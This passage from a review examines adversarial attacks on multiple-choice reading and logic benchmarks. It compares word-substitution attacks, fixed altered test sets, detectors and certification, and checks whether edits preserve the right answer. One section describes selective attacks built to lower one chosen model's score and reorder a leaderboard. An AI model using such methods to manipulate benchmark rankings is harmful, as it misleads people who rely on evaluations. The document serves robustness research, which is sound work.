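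Substituting words can make a distractor true or the correct option false. In ReClor, the question is the riskiest part to edit, because changing "must be true" to "may be true" can make several options correct.

Researchers differ in which part of an item they edit. *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning* (Yang, Malaviya and colleagues, 2020) edits the question and leaves the answers unchanged. Liong and colleagues ran both attacks on DREAM and ReClor but do not state which part they edited, so their numbers are hard to compare with anyone else's.

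### Results on undefended models

Liong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned BERT-base models from their attention experiments, using the versions of TextFooler and BERT-Attack in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks. For BERT-Attack they considered ten replacements per word. Yang and colleagues attacked RoBERTa-large on HellaSwag. In the table, the attack success rates for BERT-base are calculated from its clean and robust accuracy, and the robust accuracy for RoBERTa is calculated from its clean accuracy and the attack success rate. The last column gives the average number of altered versions the attack tried, over its first 100 successes.

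| Dataset and model | Attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Success rate (%) | Tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, BERT-base | TextFooler | 64.7 | 19.3 | 70.2 | 90.7 |
| DREAM, BERT-base | BERT-Attack | 64.7 | 3.8 | 94.1 | 64.3 |
| ReClor, BERT-base | TextFooler | 51.8 | 0.8 | 98.5 | 170.4 |
| ReClor, BERT-base | BERT-Attack | 51.8 | 2.0 | 96.1 | 103.8 |
| HellaSwag, RoBERTa-large | TextFooler, context only | 75.4 | about 13 | 82.6 | – |

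Of the 500 questions in ReClor's validation set, BERT-base answered 259 correctly before the attacks, but only 4 (0.8%) under TextFooler and 10 (2.0%) under BERT-Attack. The six-question difference does not show which attack is stronger. The defended models in the same study kept most of their accuracy.

On DREAM, TextFooler reduced BERT-base's accuracy to 19.3%, about 394 of 2,040 questions, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 3.8%, about 78. The gap may arise because dialogues contain many everyday words, names, times and prices, for which a synonym list offers few replacements, whereas a language model can always suggest another word that fits. If so, part of BERT-Attack's advantage comes from swaps such as "caught" for "missed", which change the answer. Liong and colleagues don't report human judgments of the altered dialogues, so this is a guess.

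The number of tries is low for a search. Ranking the words takes roughly one try per word, and the inputs averaged 75 tokens on DREAM and 125 on ReClor, so ranking probably used most of the tries. This suggests that the attacks often needed to replace only a few words. Each try on ReClor can also require four encoder runs, one per option. Even so, a successful attack took about one second on DREAM and two on ReClor on a single graphics card.

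These averages leave out questions where the attack failed. A failed attack goes through the whole list of words before it stops, so the average over all questions would be higher, especially for TextFooler on DREAM, where about three in ten attacks failed.

For HellaSwag, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only 2,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others, where it scored 75.4%. They restricted TextFooler to editing the context and changed the sentence encoder in its similarity filter. The attack failed to change the model's prediction in 17.4% of cases. When it succeeded, it changed 9.8% of the words on average, or about four words in a 40-word context.

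If the 17.4% refers to questions the model originally got right, which is the usual convention, robust accuracy is 75.4% × 0.174, or about 13%. If it refers to all questions, robust accuracy could be as high as 17.4%. Both figures are below the 25% chance level.

Yang and colleagues also replaced 10% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, without using the model to choose which words to change. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 63.2%, a drop of 12 points. When the attacker could see the model's scores, changing about the same share of words lowered accuracy by around 60 points. The two experiments used different lists of synonyms, but that could hardly explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

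The attack on HellaSwag also tests whether RoBERTa relies solely on the option-only cues that the partial-input tests found. The attack left the endings unchanged, so a model that chose by the endings alone would have kept its answer every time. RoBERTa changed its answer on about five questions in six, so the context clearly influences its choice. The experiment cannot show whether RoBERTa uses the meaning of the scene or something shallower, such as word overlap.

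### Substitutions made for one model and given to another

TextFooler and BERT-Attack run a new search against each model. Reusing questions already altered to fool an older model would take less computation, but whether this works depends on how well the substitutions transfer to the new model. The best evidence on transfer for multiple-choice reading comes from RACE, a dataset of school exam questions.

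An appendix to *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to build such a reusable test. Si was also the first author of the scrambled-passage experiments on DREAM. The attack, SememePSO, takes replacement words from HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks word meanings into small units. It then searches for the best combination of swaps by keeping a population of altered texts and improving it over several rounds. Si and colleagues ran the search against RoBERTa and gave the same altered questions to three other models.

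| Model | Original RACE (%) | Altered against RoBERTa (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 83.7 | 70.7 | 13.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.0 | 80.5 | 5.5 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 74.7 | 5.2 |
| BERT-large | 68.5 | 64.2 | 4.3 |

The other models lost between a third and two fifths as much as RoBERTa. BERT-large was the weakest of the four on the original questions but lost the fewest points. Si and colleagues wanted a test that would be equally hard for any model, so they left word replacement out of their benchmark.

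RoBERTa's own loss was also modest, at 13 points. RACE passages average 316 words, so the team limited the search to a population of ten texts and five rounds to keep the running time down. A longer search would probably have lowered RoBERTa's score further, but the changes might also have fitted RoBERTa more closely and so transferred no better to the other models. The team also tried random replacement, which was ineffective. This suggests that odd wording alone doesn't explain the 4 to 6 points the other models lost, and that the models share some weaknesses.

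Wang, Xu and colleagues got a different result by selecting attacks that transfer between models. They ran their attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept only the altered texts that fooled all three. These texts also fooled models that weren't used in the search. On the texts altered by TextFooler, the encoder ELECTRA scored 43.1% and a newly trained RoBERTa scored 56.5%. So some substitutions expose a weakness that many models share, but they are a minority, and a test made of questions altered against one model will usually overstate the robustness of another.

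### Whether the right answer survives the edit

An attack is a fair test only if the correct answer is still correct after the words are substituted. Similarity filters cannot guarantee this, especially for logic questions such as the following item in the style of ReClor.

> No application receives a grant unless a referee has signed it. Referees signed all of the applications from Leeds and none of the applications from York. If these statements are true, which one of the following must also be true?
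>
> (A) No application from York receives a grant.
> (B) No application from Leeds receives a grant.
> (C) Every application from Leeds receives a grant.
> (D) At least one application from York receives a grant.

The answer is A. A grant requires a signature, and York has no signatures. C is tempting but wrong because it treats a signature as sufficient.

Replacing "unless" with "if" changes the first sentence to "No application receives a grant if a referee has signed it". The right answer becomes B, because the Leeds applications all have signatures, and the passage no longer implies anything about York. The new passage is grammatical, and the attack has changed one word out of 26, or less than 4%.

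Replacing "none" with "some" leaves the question with no right answer. The passage then allows York to have both signed and unsigned applications, so A no longer follows and neither does any other option, but the answer key still lists A.

An attack program would count both edits as successes if the model stopped choosing A. In the first case, B is now correct, so the model that reasons best is the most likely to "fail". A model that ignored "unless" would keep choosing A and look robust. Attack programs usually have a list of words that they leave alone. These lists differ, but they include many short function words. They do not protect words such as "required", which an attack might replace with "requested".

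Wang, Xu and colleagues had people check altered texts to find out how often real attacks make such changes. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Five crowd workers labelled each altered text sent to them, and the team kept a text only if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

Most of the rejected examples never reached a person, so the paper's summary overstates its finding that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. According to the paper's breakdown, an automatic filter first removed 60–80% of the generated examples, either because they failed to fool the other models or because they changed more than 15% of the words. An example that fools only one model may still be valid. Of the examples that passed the filter, 30–40% were rejected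 because the workers disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed, so people rejected roughly half to two thirds of what they saw.

Even that share may not apply to attacks in general. An edit that changes the correct answer should change the prediction of every competent model, so a filter that keeps only edits that fool several models at once will collect invalid ones. The 15% cap on changed words has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the worst texts before anyone reads them.

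QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, is the closest of the five tasks to reading comprehension. Workers often could not tell what the right label was for its altered texts. Before filtering, their agreement was 0.05 on texts altered by TextFooler and 0.14 on those altered by BERT-Attack, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

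AdvGLUE includes no multiple-choice reading test. The closest check on one comes from Si and colleagues, who also rewrote RACE passages with an automatic paraphraser. Annotators judged 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable, 13 of them because the passage had lost key information. This 30% rate has a sampling error of about 13 points either way. Si and colleagues report no such check for their word substitutions.

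If half of the successful attacks in Liong and colleagues' study changed the right answer, a share chosen purely for illustration, counting them as failures would raise BERT-base's accuracy from 3.8% to at most about 34% on DREAM under BERT-Attack, and from 0.8% to at most about 26% on ReClor under TextFooler. Both corrected figures are about one point above chance. They are upper bounds because a search that had to reject invalid versions would continue and find valid ones for some questions. Even with this generous allowance for invalid attacks, accuracy would still drop by 25 to 30 points.

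Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) asked whether the altered texts look like anything a person would write. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, they trained a BERT classifier to tell altered texts from originals, first on texts with arbitrary synonym swaps or similar edits, and then on texts that had fooled a model. The classifier outputs the probability that a text is an attack.

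They then changed the existing attacks so that an altered text counts only if the detector gives it a probability below 0.5. The attacks could continue searching until they found a version that fooled both the model and the detector. The table shows their success rates against BERT-base, as a percentage of the questions it originally answered correctly.

| Task | TextFooler | TextFooler with detector | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack with detector |
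|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, sentences) | 80.5 | 35.2 | 84.7 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, phrases) | 61.0 | 31.4 | 87.2 | 11.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews, full texts) | 86.6 | 40.4 | 87.5 | 18.9 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 86.5 | 38.3 | 89.8 | 15.2 |

Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that language models are less fragile than earlier attack papers claimed. That seems right for attacks that have to pass as ordinary text, but what the detector flags depends on its training data. Its training examples came from the attacks it was later used on, so it may have learned patterns specific to those attacks rather than unnaturalness in general. It also flagged some unaltered texts, including 18.9% of those from SST-2 in the TextFooler version, so the rule excludes some natural wordings too. An attack designed from the start to evade the detector might do better.

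More importantly for ReClor, a substitution that sounds natural can still change the correct answer. "No application receives a grant if a referee has signed it" reads normally but reverses the answer, while "He has just overlooked it" is unnatural but doesn't change it. A detector of odd wording would tend to pass the first and reject the second. For logic questions, checking that the answer is preserved seems to require having people answer the altered versions, and there is no sign that anyone has done this for the word attacks on DREAM, ReClor or HellaSwag.

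### Selective attacks on a language-model benchmark

The results so far concern encoder models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran similar searches against large language models that answer with a letter. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 285 questions sampled from MMLU, a four-option test of general and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. The attack could edit the question and the instruction but not the options, and it used the model's probabilities for the letters A to D.

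They wanted an attack that would lower one chosen model's score without affecting its competitors' scores, which could change the order of models on a leaderboard. They began with ordinary attacks. The most effective was BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| BAE aimed at | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74 | 69 | 59 |
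| Qwen2-7B | **52** | 60 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | **53** | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 64 | **47** |

The model under attack lost 12 to 22 points, and the other two lost 5 to 9. The pattern on RACE was similar, with the other models losing a little over a third as much as RoBERTa, the target. The gap was also large enough to change the ranking, as Qwen2-7B led by five points on the original questions but trailed Llama-3.1-8B by eight on the questions altered to attack Qwen2-7B.

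Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that an altered question counts only if the target gets it wrong and the other two models get it right. When Mistral-7B was the target, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. For the other two targets, some of the published scores cover only college chemistry, while the baselines cover all 57 subjects, so those drops are not meaningful.

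This rule also helps check validity, because an edit has probably not changed the right answer if two other models still choose the original one. The check is weak, since the models may make the same mistake, but it addresses validity more directly than a similarity score does. The AdvGLUE filter kept edits that fooled every model, so it tended to favor edits that changed the right answer.

They also trained a language model to write paraphrases that one particular model would answer incorrectly. After two rounds of training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy had fallen from 81% to 72%, while Mistral-7B lost one point and Llama-3.1-8B lost four.

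Dubrovsky and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from one family and suggest that larger ones may be more sensitive. But the largest model in that comparison was always the target, and targets lose more whatever their size. Llama-3.2-11B and Llama-3.2-3B each lost 17 points when it was the target of BAE.

The drops on MMLU are much smaller than those on DREAM and ReClor, but the models do not account for all of the difference. The MMLU attack could not change the answer options, and it used different filters and a different search procedure. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge, which a model does not lose when a question is worded slightly oddly. The study does not include DREAM, ReClor or HellaSwag, so it cannot show how a lettered prompt would change the results there.

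### Upper and lower limits

Accuracy after TextFooler or BERT-Attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Both attacks go through the words in order and keep the best change at each step, so they can miss a pair of changes that would work together but do little alone.

How loose this limit is depends on the settings. On SST-2, a set of film-review phrases, AdvGLUE reports attack success rates of 95.4% for TextFooler and 39.8% for BERT-Attack, averaged over the three models attacked. Wang, Bao and colleagues measured 61.0% and 87.2% respectively against BERT-base, so TextFooler was the stronger attack in the first study and BERT-Attack in the second. If an attacker may use either, a question counts as correct only if the model withstands both, so the combined robust accuracy can be no higher than the lower of the two robust accuracies. For BERT-base on DREAM, that is 3.8%.

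The upper limit also holds only for the edits the attack allows. If some of those edits change the right answer, a model's accuracy on the edits that preserve it can be higher than the limit.

Certification gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy under word substitution. Ye and colleagues used random smoothing to obtain the film-review figure of 87.35%. Robin Jia and colleagues and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues introduced a more direct method in 2019. It draws a region around the vectors of each word's permitted synonyms and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that the model's scores can take inside it. Wang, Bao and colleagues note that this method is hard to apply to deep networks and lowers accuracy on unaltered text.

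Multiple-choice questions add a difficulty of their own. Let $x$ stand for a permitted version of the passage, $s_r(x)$ for the score of the right option and $s_j(x)$ for the score of distractor $j$. The model is safe if $s_r(x) > s_j(x)$ for every $x$ and every $j$. An encoder scores the options separately, so the simplest proof bounds each score separately and checks that

$$\min_x s_r(x) > \max_j \max_x s_j(x).$$

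This condition is stricter than necessary because it compares the right option's lowest score with a distractor's highest score, and the two may come from different versions of the passage. Suppose one version gives the right option 3 and the distractor 2, and the only other version gives them 5 and 4. The right option always wins by one point, yet the check fails because 3 is less than 4. A useful proof for DREAM or ReClor would have to bound the difference between the scores directly. Random smoothing avoids this problem by choosing the option the model picks most often across randomly reworded copies of the question, but the model then has to answer well on those copies.

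There appear to be no certified results for DREAM, ReClor or HellaSwag. This hardly matters for undefended BERT-base, since attacks have already brought the upper limit on its accuracy under attack down to 0.8% on ReClor, and a certified lower limit would be close to zero. Certification matters more for defended models, whose accuracy under attack is high enough that a better search might lower it. A certificate would also depend on the list of permitted synonyms. If the list for ReClor allowed "if" in place of "unless", a certificate for the grant question would prove that the model keeps choosing A even when the right answer is B.

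## Fixed test sets with altered questions

A searched attack builds new altered questions for every model, so two models' robust accuracies come from different questions. A fixed test set gives every model the same questions. Researchers alter each question once, by a rule that does not depend on the models under test, and ask people to check that each question in a sample still has one right answer. Anyone can later add a new model without rerunning the old ones.

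The score has a different meaning, though. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model answers version $x$ of a question correctly and 0 if it does not. Let $x_i'$ be the single altered version of question $i$ in the fixed set, and let $B(x_i)$ be all the versions that the budget allows. The two accuracies are

$$\text{fixed-set} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c(x_i'), \qquad \text{robust} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{x \in B(x_i)} c(x).$$

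Fixed-set accuracy estimates how often a model answers correctly under a typical alteration, while robust accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every allowed version correctly. Suppose each question has 20 allowed versions and the model fails each one 5% of the time, independently. Its expected accuracy on the fixed set is 95%, but its robust accuracy is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A fixed set is therefore well suited to measuring performance on typos or unusual distractors, but poorly suited to measuring it against an adversary.

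### AdvRACE: one reading exam altered four ways

The study most relevant to DREAM uses RACE, which also consists of English exam questions for Chinese students. After giving up on word replacement, Si and colleagues built the AdvRACE benchmark from attacks that need no target model, applying four of them to all 4,934 questions in the RACE test set.

1. **Inserted sentences.** A program turns the question into a similar statement about something else. It replaces nouns and numbers with words that have nearby word vectors, and one verb, adjective or adverb with its opposite. If nothing changes, which happens for 28.9% of questions, it inserts "not". It then attaches a randomly chosen wrong option and puts the result at a random point in the passage. The program does this twice per question, with different distractors.
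2. **Swapped letters.** The program swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, so that "parking" becomes "pakring". It alters only words of four or more letters that appear in the question, or that appear in the passage and also in the question or options. This comes to 7.1% of all words.
3. **Extracted distractors.** A model trained to find answers inside passages picks out 20 likely phrases, and the program keeps three that share few words with each other or with the right answer. These replace the original wrong options.
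4. **Generated distractors.** A language model trained on exam questions writes 50 candidate wrong options from the passage and question, and the program keeps three that differ enough from one another.

One printed example asks what a man called Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, and a wrong option is to build an art centre for children. The program inserted a sentence that ends with the words of that option but is about a Zimmerman trying to dissuade a Mr. Morrison. A careful reader would find the sentence strange and ignore it, because it concerns other people.

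Si and colleagues trained four encoder models on the ordinary RACE questions and tested them on all five versions. They also gave 50 questions from each version to paid professional annotators, who could mark a question as unanswerable. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns give the share of the 50 questions that the annotators considered answerable, and their accuracy on those.

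| Version | BERT-large | XLNet | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge | Answerable | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inserted sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 98 | 89.8 |
| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Extracted distractors | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 98 | 95.9 |
| Generated distractors | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 98 | 93.9 |

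Two inserted sentences, about 34 words in a passage of 316, reduced BERT's accuracy to chance level. The insertions changed at least 63% of BERT's answers that had been right to wrong, and at least 20% of ALBERT's. These minimums assume that the insertions never changed a wrong answer to a right one.

The human check is good evidence that the altered questions remain answerable, but its samples are small. With one unanswerable question in a sample of 50, the true share could be as high as one in ten. Si and colleagues attribute all the annotators' mistakes to ordinary misreading, not to the alterations. But the annotators made no mistakes on the 50 original questions and 13 on the 197 altered ones they considered answerable, so the alterations probably made the questions slightly harder for people too. The models' accuracy fell far more, by 12 to 43 points depending on the model and the attack.

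The four models rank in the same order on all five versions, so AdvRACE would not change anyone's choice between them. The gaps between models do change, with ALBERT leading BERT by 17.5 points on the original questions and by almost 44 on the ones with inserted sentences. In the selective attacks on MMLU, by contrast, questions altered against one model reversed the ranking.

Si and colleagues conclude that models with higher original accuracy generally lose a smaller proportion of it under attack. This is clear for inserted sentences and swapped letters, but not for the two attacks that replace distractors. On generated distractors, all four models lose about 18% of their original accuracy. On extracted distractors, which are phrases taken from the passage, BERT loses 52% and ALBERT, which started with higher accuracy, loses 40%, but their losses in percentage points are nearly equal, at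 36 and 34.

Phrases copied from the passage work well because the right answers in RACE do not appear there word for word. A copied phrase therefore matches the passage better than the right answer does, and a model that relies on word overlap will prefer it. The earlier DREAM experiment, which added a random sentence from the dialogue to each distractor, exploited the same weakness. It was also a fixed alteration, made without using the model's outputs.

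Some of the extracted phrases may be correct answers. In another printed example, a six-year-old comes home crying with zeroes on his Chinese spelling test, and the question asks why he was in tears. The official answer is that he failed the Chinese exam, but the extracted phrase, "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", also seems correct. Such cases are probably uncommon, because the annotators could reject a question for having several correct options, and they rejected only one of the 50 with extracted distractors for any reason. Even if a tenth of the questions had this fault, it would explain at most 10 of the 34 to 36 points lost.

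Extraction would need more care on DREAM, where some right answers appear word for word in the dialogue. Many DREAM questions also ask for a time, price or place, and the obvious phrase to extract is often already one of the options. In the train example, the best phrase would be 4:15, which is already an option. Si and colleagues say that other researchers can easily apply their procedure to other reading datasets, and that seems right for the letter swaps and inserted sentences.

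ALBERT's average accuracy over the four altered versions in AdvRACE is 66.3%. An attacker who could choose the most damaging alteration for each question would reduce this to at most 52.0%, ALBERT's score on extracted distractors. The accuracy could be much lower, because the published totals do not show whether the same questions fail in each version. It could even be zero, if every question fails in at least one version.

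Adding altered questions to the training data raised scores on AdvRACE, but Si and colleagues found that the model had partly learned to recognize the machine-made edits.

### HellaSwag-Pro: seven variants of a scene

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents variants of HellaSwag questions in English and Chinese to test whether large language models understand everyday situations or have memorized patterns of expression. The benchmark contains 11,200 cases of seven kinds, and the team tested 41 language models on it. Because HellaSwag exists only in English, the team first built a Chinese version with 12,000 questions.

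The table lists the seven kinds and how each might apply to the earlier question about a boy with a flat tyre. The correct ending was that he holds the inner tube under water and looks for bubbles.

| Kind of variant | What it might do to the question |
|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Describe the same scene in other words |
| Reverse conversion | Give the ending and ask what came before it |
| Causal inference | Ask why the boy holds the tube under water |
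| Sentence ordering | Mix up the steps and ask for the right order |
| Scenario refinement | Change the scene so that a different ending fits |
| Negative transformation | Ask which ending is least likely |
| Critical testing | Remove the detail that settles the answer |

Of the seven kinds of variant in HellaSwag-Pro, only the restatement is label-preserving in the sense used for word-substitution attacks. The other six are new questions about the same scene, and a model may fail them because they are harder. For example, putting steps in order requires tracking several events, while choosing an ending requires judging only one, so a model that handles rewording well could still score low on the ordering variant. HellaSwag-Pro measures how broadly a model can apply its knowledge of a scene, which is closer to the original purpose of commonsense tests than robustness to an attacker is.

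Li and colleagues report a model's accuracy on the original questions and on the variants, along with its consistency, which is the share of cases in which it answers both the original and its variant correctly. A model therefore gets no consistency credit for a variant when it misunderstood the original scene.

The consistency score, the share of pairs in which a model answers both the original and the variant correctly, is more informative when the two separate accuracies leave a wider range of values possible. If a model is right on a share $p$ of the originals and a share $q$ of the variants, its consistency must lie between $p+q-1$ and the smaller of $p$ and $q$. With 95% on the originals and 70% on the variants, consistency must be between 65% and 70%, so measuring it adds little. With 70% and 60%, it can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and only the paired score shows whether the model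 solves the same scenes each time.

The 41 models were far from robust on these variants, and their robustness differed between the English and Chinese tests. This difference is hard to attribute to the variants alone, because the English questions come from a dataset that has been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data, while the Chinese questions were new.

### ReClor-plus: removing the right answer

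Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, kept ReClor's passages and changed the options. Their ReClor-plus has three versions of the questions. The first shuffles the options. The second replaces the right option with "none of the other options is correct" and adds "You can also say there is no correct answer" to the question. The third does both.

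In the speed-camera question, option C (the bypass) would become "none of the other options is correct", and C would still be the right answer. To choose it, a model has to recognize that the drivers' complaints, the cost of police patrols and the unchanged speed limit don't weaken the council's argument. It can't just look for the option that most resembles a right answer, because that option has been replaced.

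Bao and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer with a letter. They also tested three encoder models that had extra training on logical structure before or during fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on ReClor in percent.

| Model | Original | Shuffled | Right answer replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| LReasoner | 73.2 | 71.0 | 23.2 | 34.2 |
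| MERIt | 79.6 | 79.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| AMR-LDA | 81.2 | 81.2 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

Replacing the right answer lowered GPT-4's accuracy by almost 73 points, to well below the 25% chance level. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 somewhat on the version with both changes but lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 18.5% to 10.9%. Bao and colleagues take the results as a sign that language models, including encoders, may lack strong logical reasoning abilities.

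That conclusion is too strong, especially for the encoders. An encoder scores each option separately, so its score for "none of the other options is correct" cannot depend on what the other options are. It could still choose this option if its scores were on an absolute scale, because the three wrong options would then score low and leave "none" with the highest score. But fine-tuning only trains it to score right options above the distractors they appear with, and the ordinary training questions do not use this sentence in place of the right answer. The encoders' 23% to 34% mostly reflects how they happen to score an unfamiliar sentence.

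Extra training data supports this reading. When Bao and colleagues trained AMR-LDA on ReClor together with two versions of LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil-service exams, its score on the original ReClor questions rose from 81.2% to 97.0%. Its score on the replaced version fell from 33.6% to 29.0%. (A gain of 16 points from adding questions from other exams is surprising, and some overlap between the merged training data and the test questions could explain it.)

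GPT-4 does see all the options, so its low score needs a different explanation. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it allows the model to say there is no correct answer but also requires it to return only a letter. A model that writes "There is no correct answer" has understood the question, but the scoring program finds no letter to match.

The wording of ReClor questions may also be at fault. Many ask which option *most* weakens or *most* strengthens an argument. If the strongest option is removed, the next strongest arguably becomes the right answer, even if it affects the argument only slightly. Questions that ask what must be true don't have this problem. In the grant question, where referees signed applications from Leeds but not from York, removing the right answer leaves three statements that don't follow, so "none" is clearly correct. Reporting accuracy by question type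 would help to show whether errors come from faulty logic or from the superlatives.

Independent evidence indicates that models are worse at rejecting wrong options than at supporting right ones. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) describes new questions about the reasoning behind each option of ReClor items. Vicuna 13B, an open language model given five worked examples, answered 78.2% of the questions about why a right option is right, but only 40.1% of those about why a wrong one is wrong. DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on ReClor, scored 66.0% on the ordinary questions and 33.1% on the new ones.

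Prompted accuracy was only 32.0% on the new questions whose right answer is "None of the above choices". It was 40.9% when one of the worked examples in the prompt had that answer, so part of the difficulty is that models are biased against choosing "none". GPT-4's 14.5% dates from 2023 and came from a prompt without examples, so it is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

### The order of the options

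Shuffling the options barely affected any of the models in the ReClor table. MERIt and AMR-LDA scored exactly the same on the original questions before and after shuffling, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the separate scoring of options. LReasoner's score changed by 2 points, and by 11 on the replaced version, which separate scoring cannot explain. The order of the options therefore does not affect most of the attack results for DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag, which concern encoders.

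The order of the answer options can affect how a language model answers a lettered prompt. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng et al., 2023) traces this effect mainly to the letters themselves, because models give some of the letters A to D extra probability regardless of the text beside them.

Shuffling the answer options is a weak test for a preference for one letter. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and picks A for the rest. If A is right a quarter of the time, the model scores 70%. It still scores about 70% after a random shuffle, because A is still right about a quarter of the time. The preference shows up in the score only if every right answer is moved to the same letter. The model then scores 100% if that letter is A and 60% if it is D.

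A drop after shuffling must therefore have another cause. The model may have memorized the original letters, or its favourite letter may have been right unusually often in the original order. The shuffle may also have spoiled some questions, for instance by moving an option that reads "both B and D are correct", a problem mentioned in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). That study tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on questions whose options were reordered so that the right answer always moved to a new letter. On LogiQA, its accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.3% with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 47.3% to 41.6% with several. On a set of school science questions, it changed by half a point or less.

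Bao and colleagues found a much larger effect on LogiQAv2, a newer version of LogiQA. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 52.3% to 26.2% and GPT-3.5's from 50.9% to 27.0%, both close to chance. They say LogiQAv2 came out too late to be in these models' training data, and they treat it as the more reliable measure of reasoning.

But memorized letters would lower scores on the older datasets, which the models may have seen, and not on a dataset they had never seen. GPT-4 lost only 3 points on ReClor and gained almost 10 on the original LogiQA. A model that really chose at random after a shuffle also could not have reached 52% before it. The encoders kept their scores on the shuffled LogiQAv2, while the smaller language models, which also answered with letters, fell to 22% or less after training on the merged data. A mismatch between the shuffled options and the answer key in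 the letter prompts would produce this pattern, and it seems more likely than a reasoning failure that appears on only one dataset.

The effect may be smaller on LogiQAv2. *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the accuracy of LLaMA, Meta's open model, varied considerably with the order of the options, and some orders produced outliers. Extra training on logically consistent text reduced this variation.

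Two recent studies of medical questions found very little sensitivity to option order, but both used tests that could miss it. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), shuffling the wrong options lowered accuracy by about one point, from 83.6% to 82.5% for the best model. The right answer kept its place, so this test could not detect a preference for a letter or a memorized answer letter. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) shuffled all four options and found average changes of less than one point for every model. This test could detect memorized letters but not a preference for A, as in the example above. Both studies reported only total accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

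### Logic problems in other words

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026) measured those individual changes on generated problems in which the model has to work out an order, such as who stands in front of whom. It presented each problem in two ways and recorded whether the model got both right, both wrong or one of each. Adding irrelevant statements left GPT-5-mini's accuracy almost unchanged, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so the extra statements affected about three problems in ten.

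The two accuracies alone would suggest that GPT-5-mini ignores irrelevant statements. Some of those changes may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Asking each original question twice would show how many. Without that baseline, the 29% is an upper limit on the effect of the irrelevant statements.

A model can be consistent without being competent if it gets both versions of a problem wrong. The study therefore separates "robust correctness", which requires two right answers, from "invariance", which also counts pairs of wrong answers. The distinction matters for the HellaSwag results without the question, where small models often repeated the same wrong answer.

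Some changes to a problem affect accuracy much more than others. Reordering the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording the premises as well, for example by turning "Ann is in front of Ben" into "Ben is behind Ann", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Qwen3.5-27B's answer matched its earlier one on 75.2% of problems when only the syntax changed, but on 60.2% when the new version used negation.

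The problems are artificial, but ReClor uses similar wording. "No application receives a grant unless a referee has signed it" has several equivalent forms, such as "only applications signed by a referee receive grants", and a model that loses track of converses and negations would probably handle some of these forms worse than others. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) finds that even strong language models often change their predictions between logically equivalent inputs and generalize poorly to logical forms they have not seen before.

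Generated logic problems also avoid the weakness of word substitution, which can change the right answer without anyone knowing. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) describes a method that edits a problem in symbolic form, for instance by changing a logical operator, and then translates it back into English. A program can compute the right answer from the edited formula, so a model that noticed a change from "unless" to "if" would not be marked wrong for adjusting its answer. Regardless of size or family, models sometimes adapted correctly to these edits but often failed to follow the consequences. However, the method needs problems that already have a symbolic form, and ReClor's arguments about traffic, medicine or business mostly do not.

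### Edits that people really make

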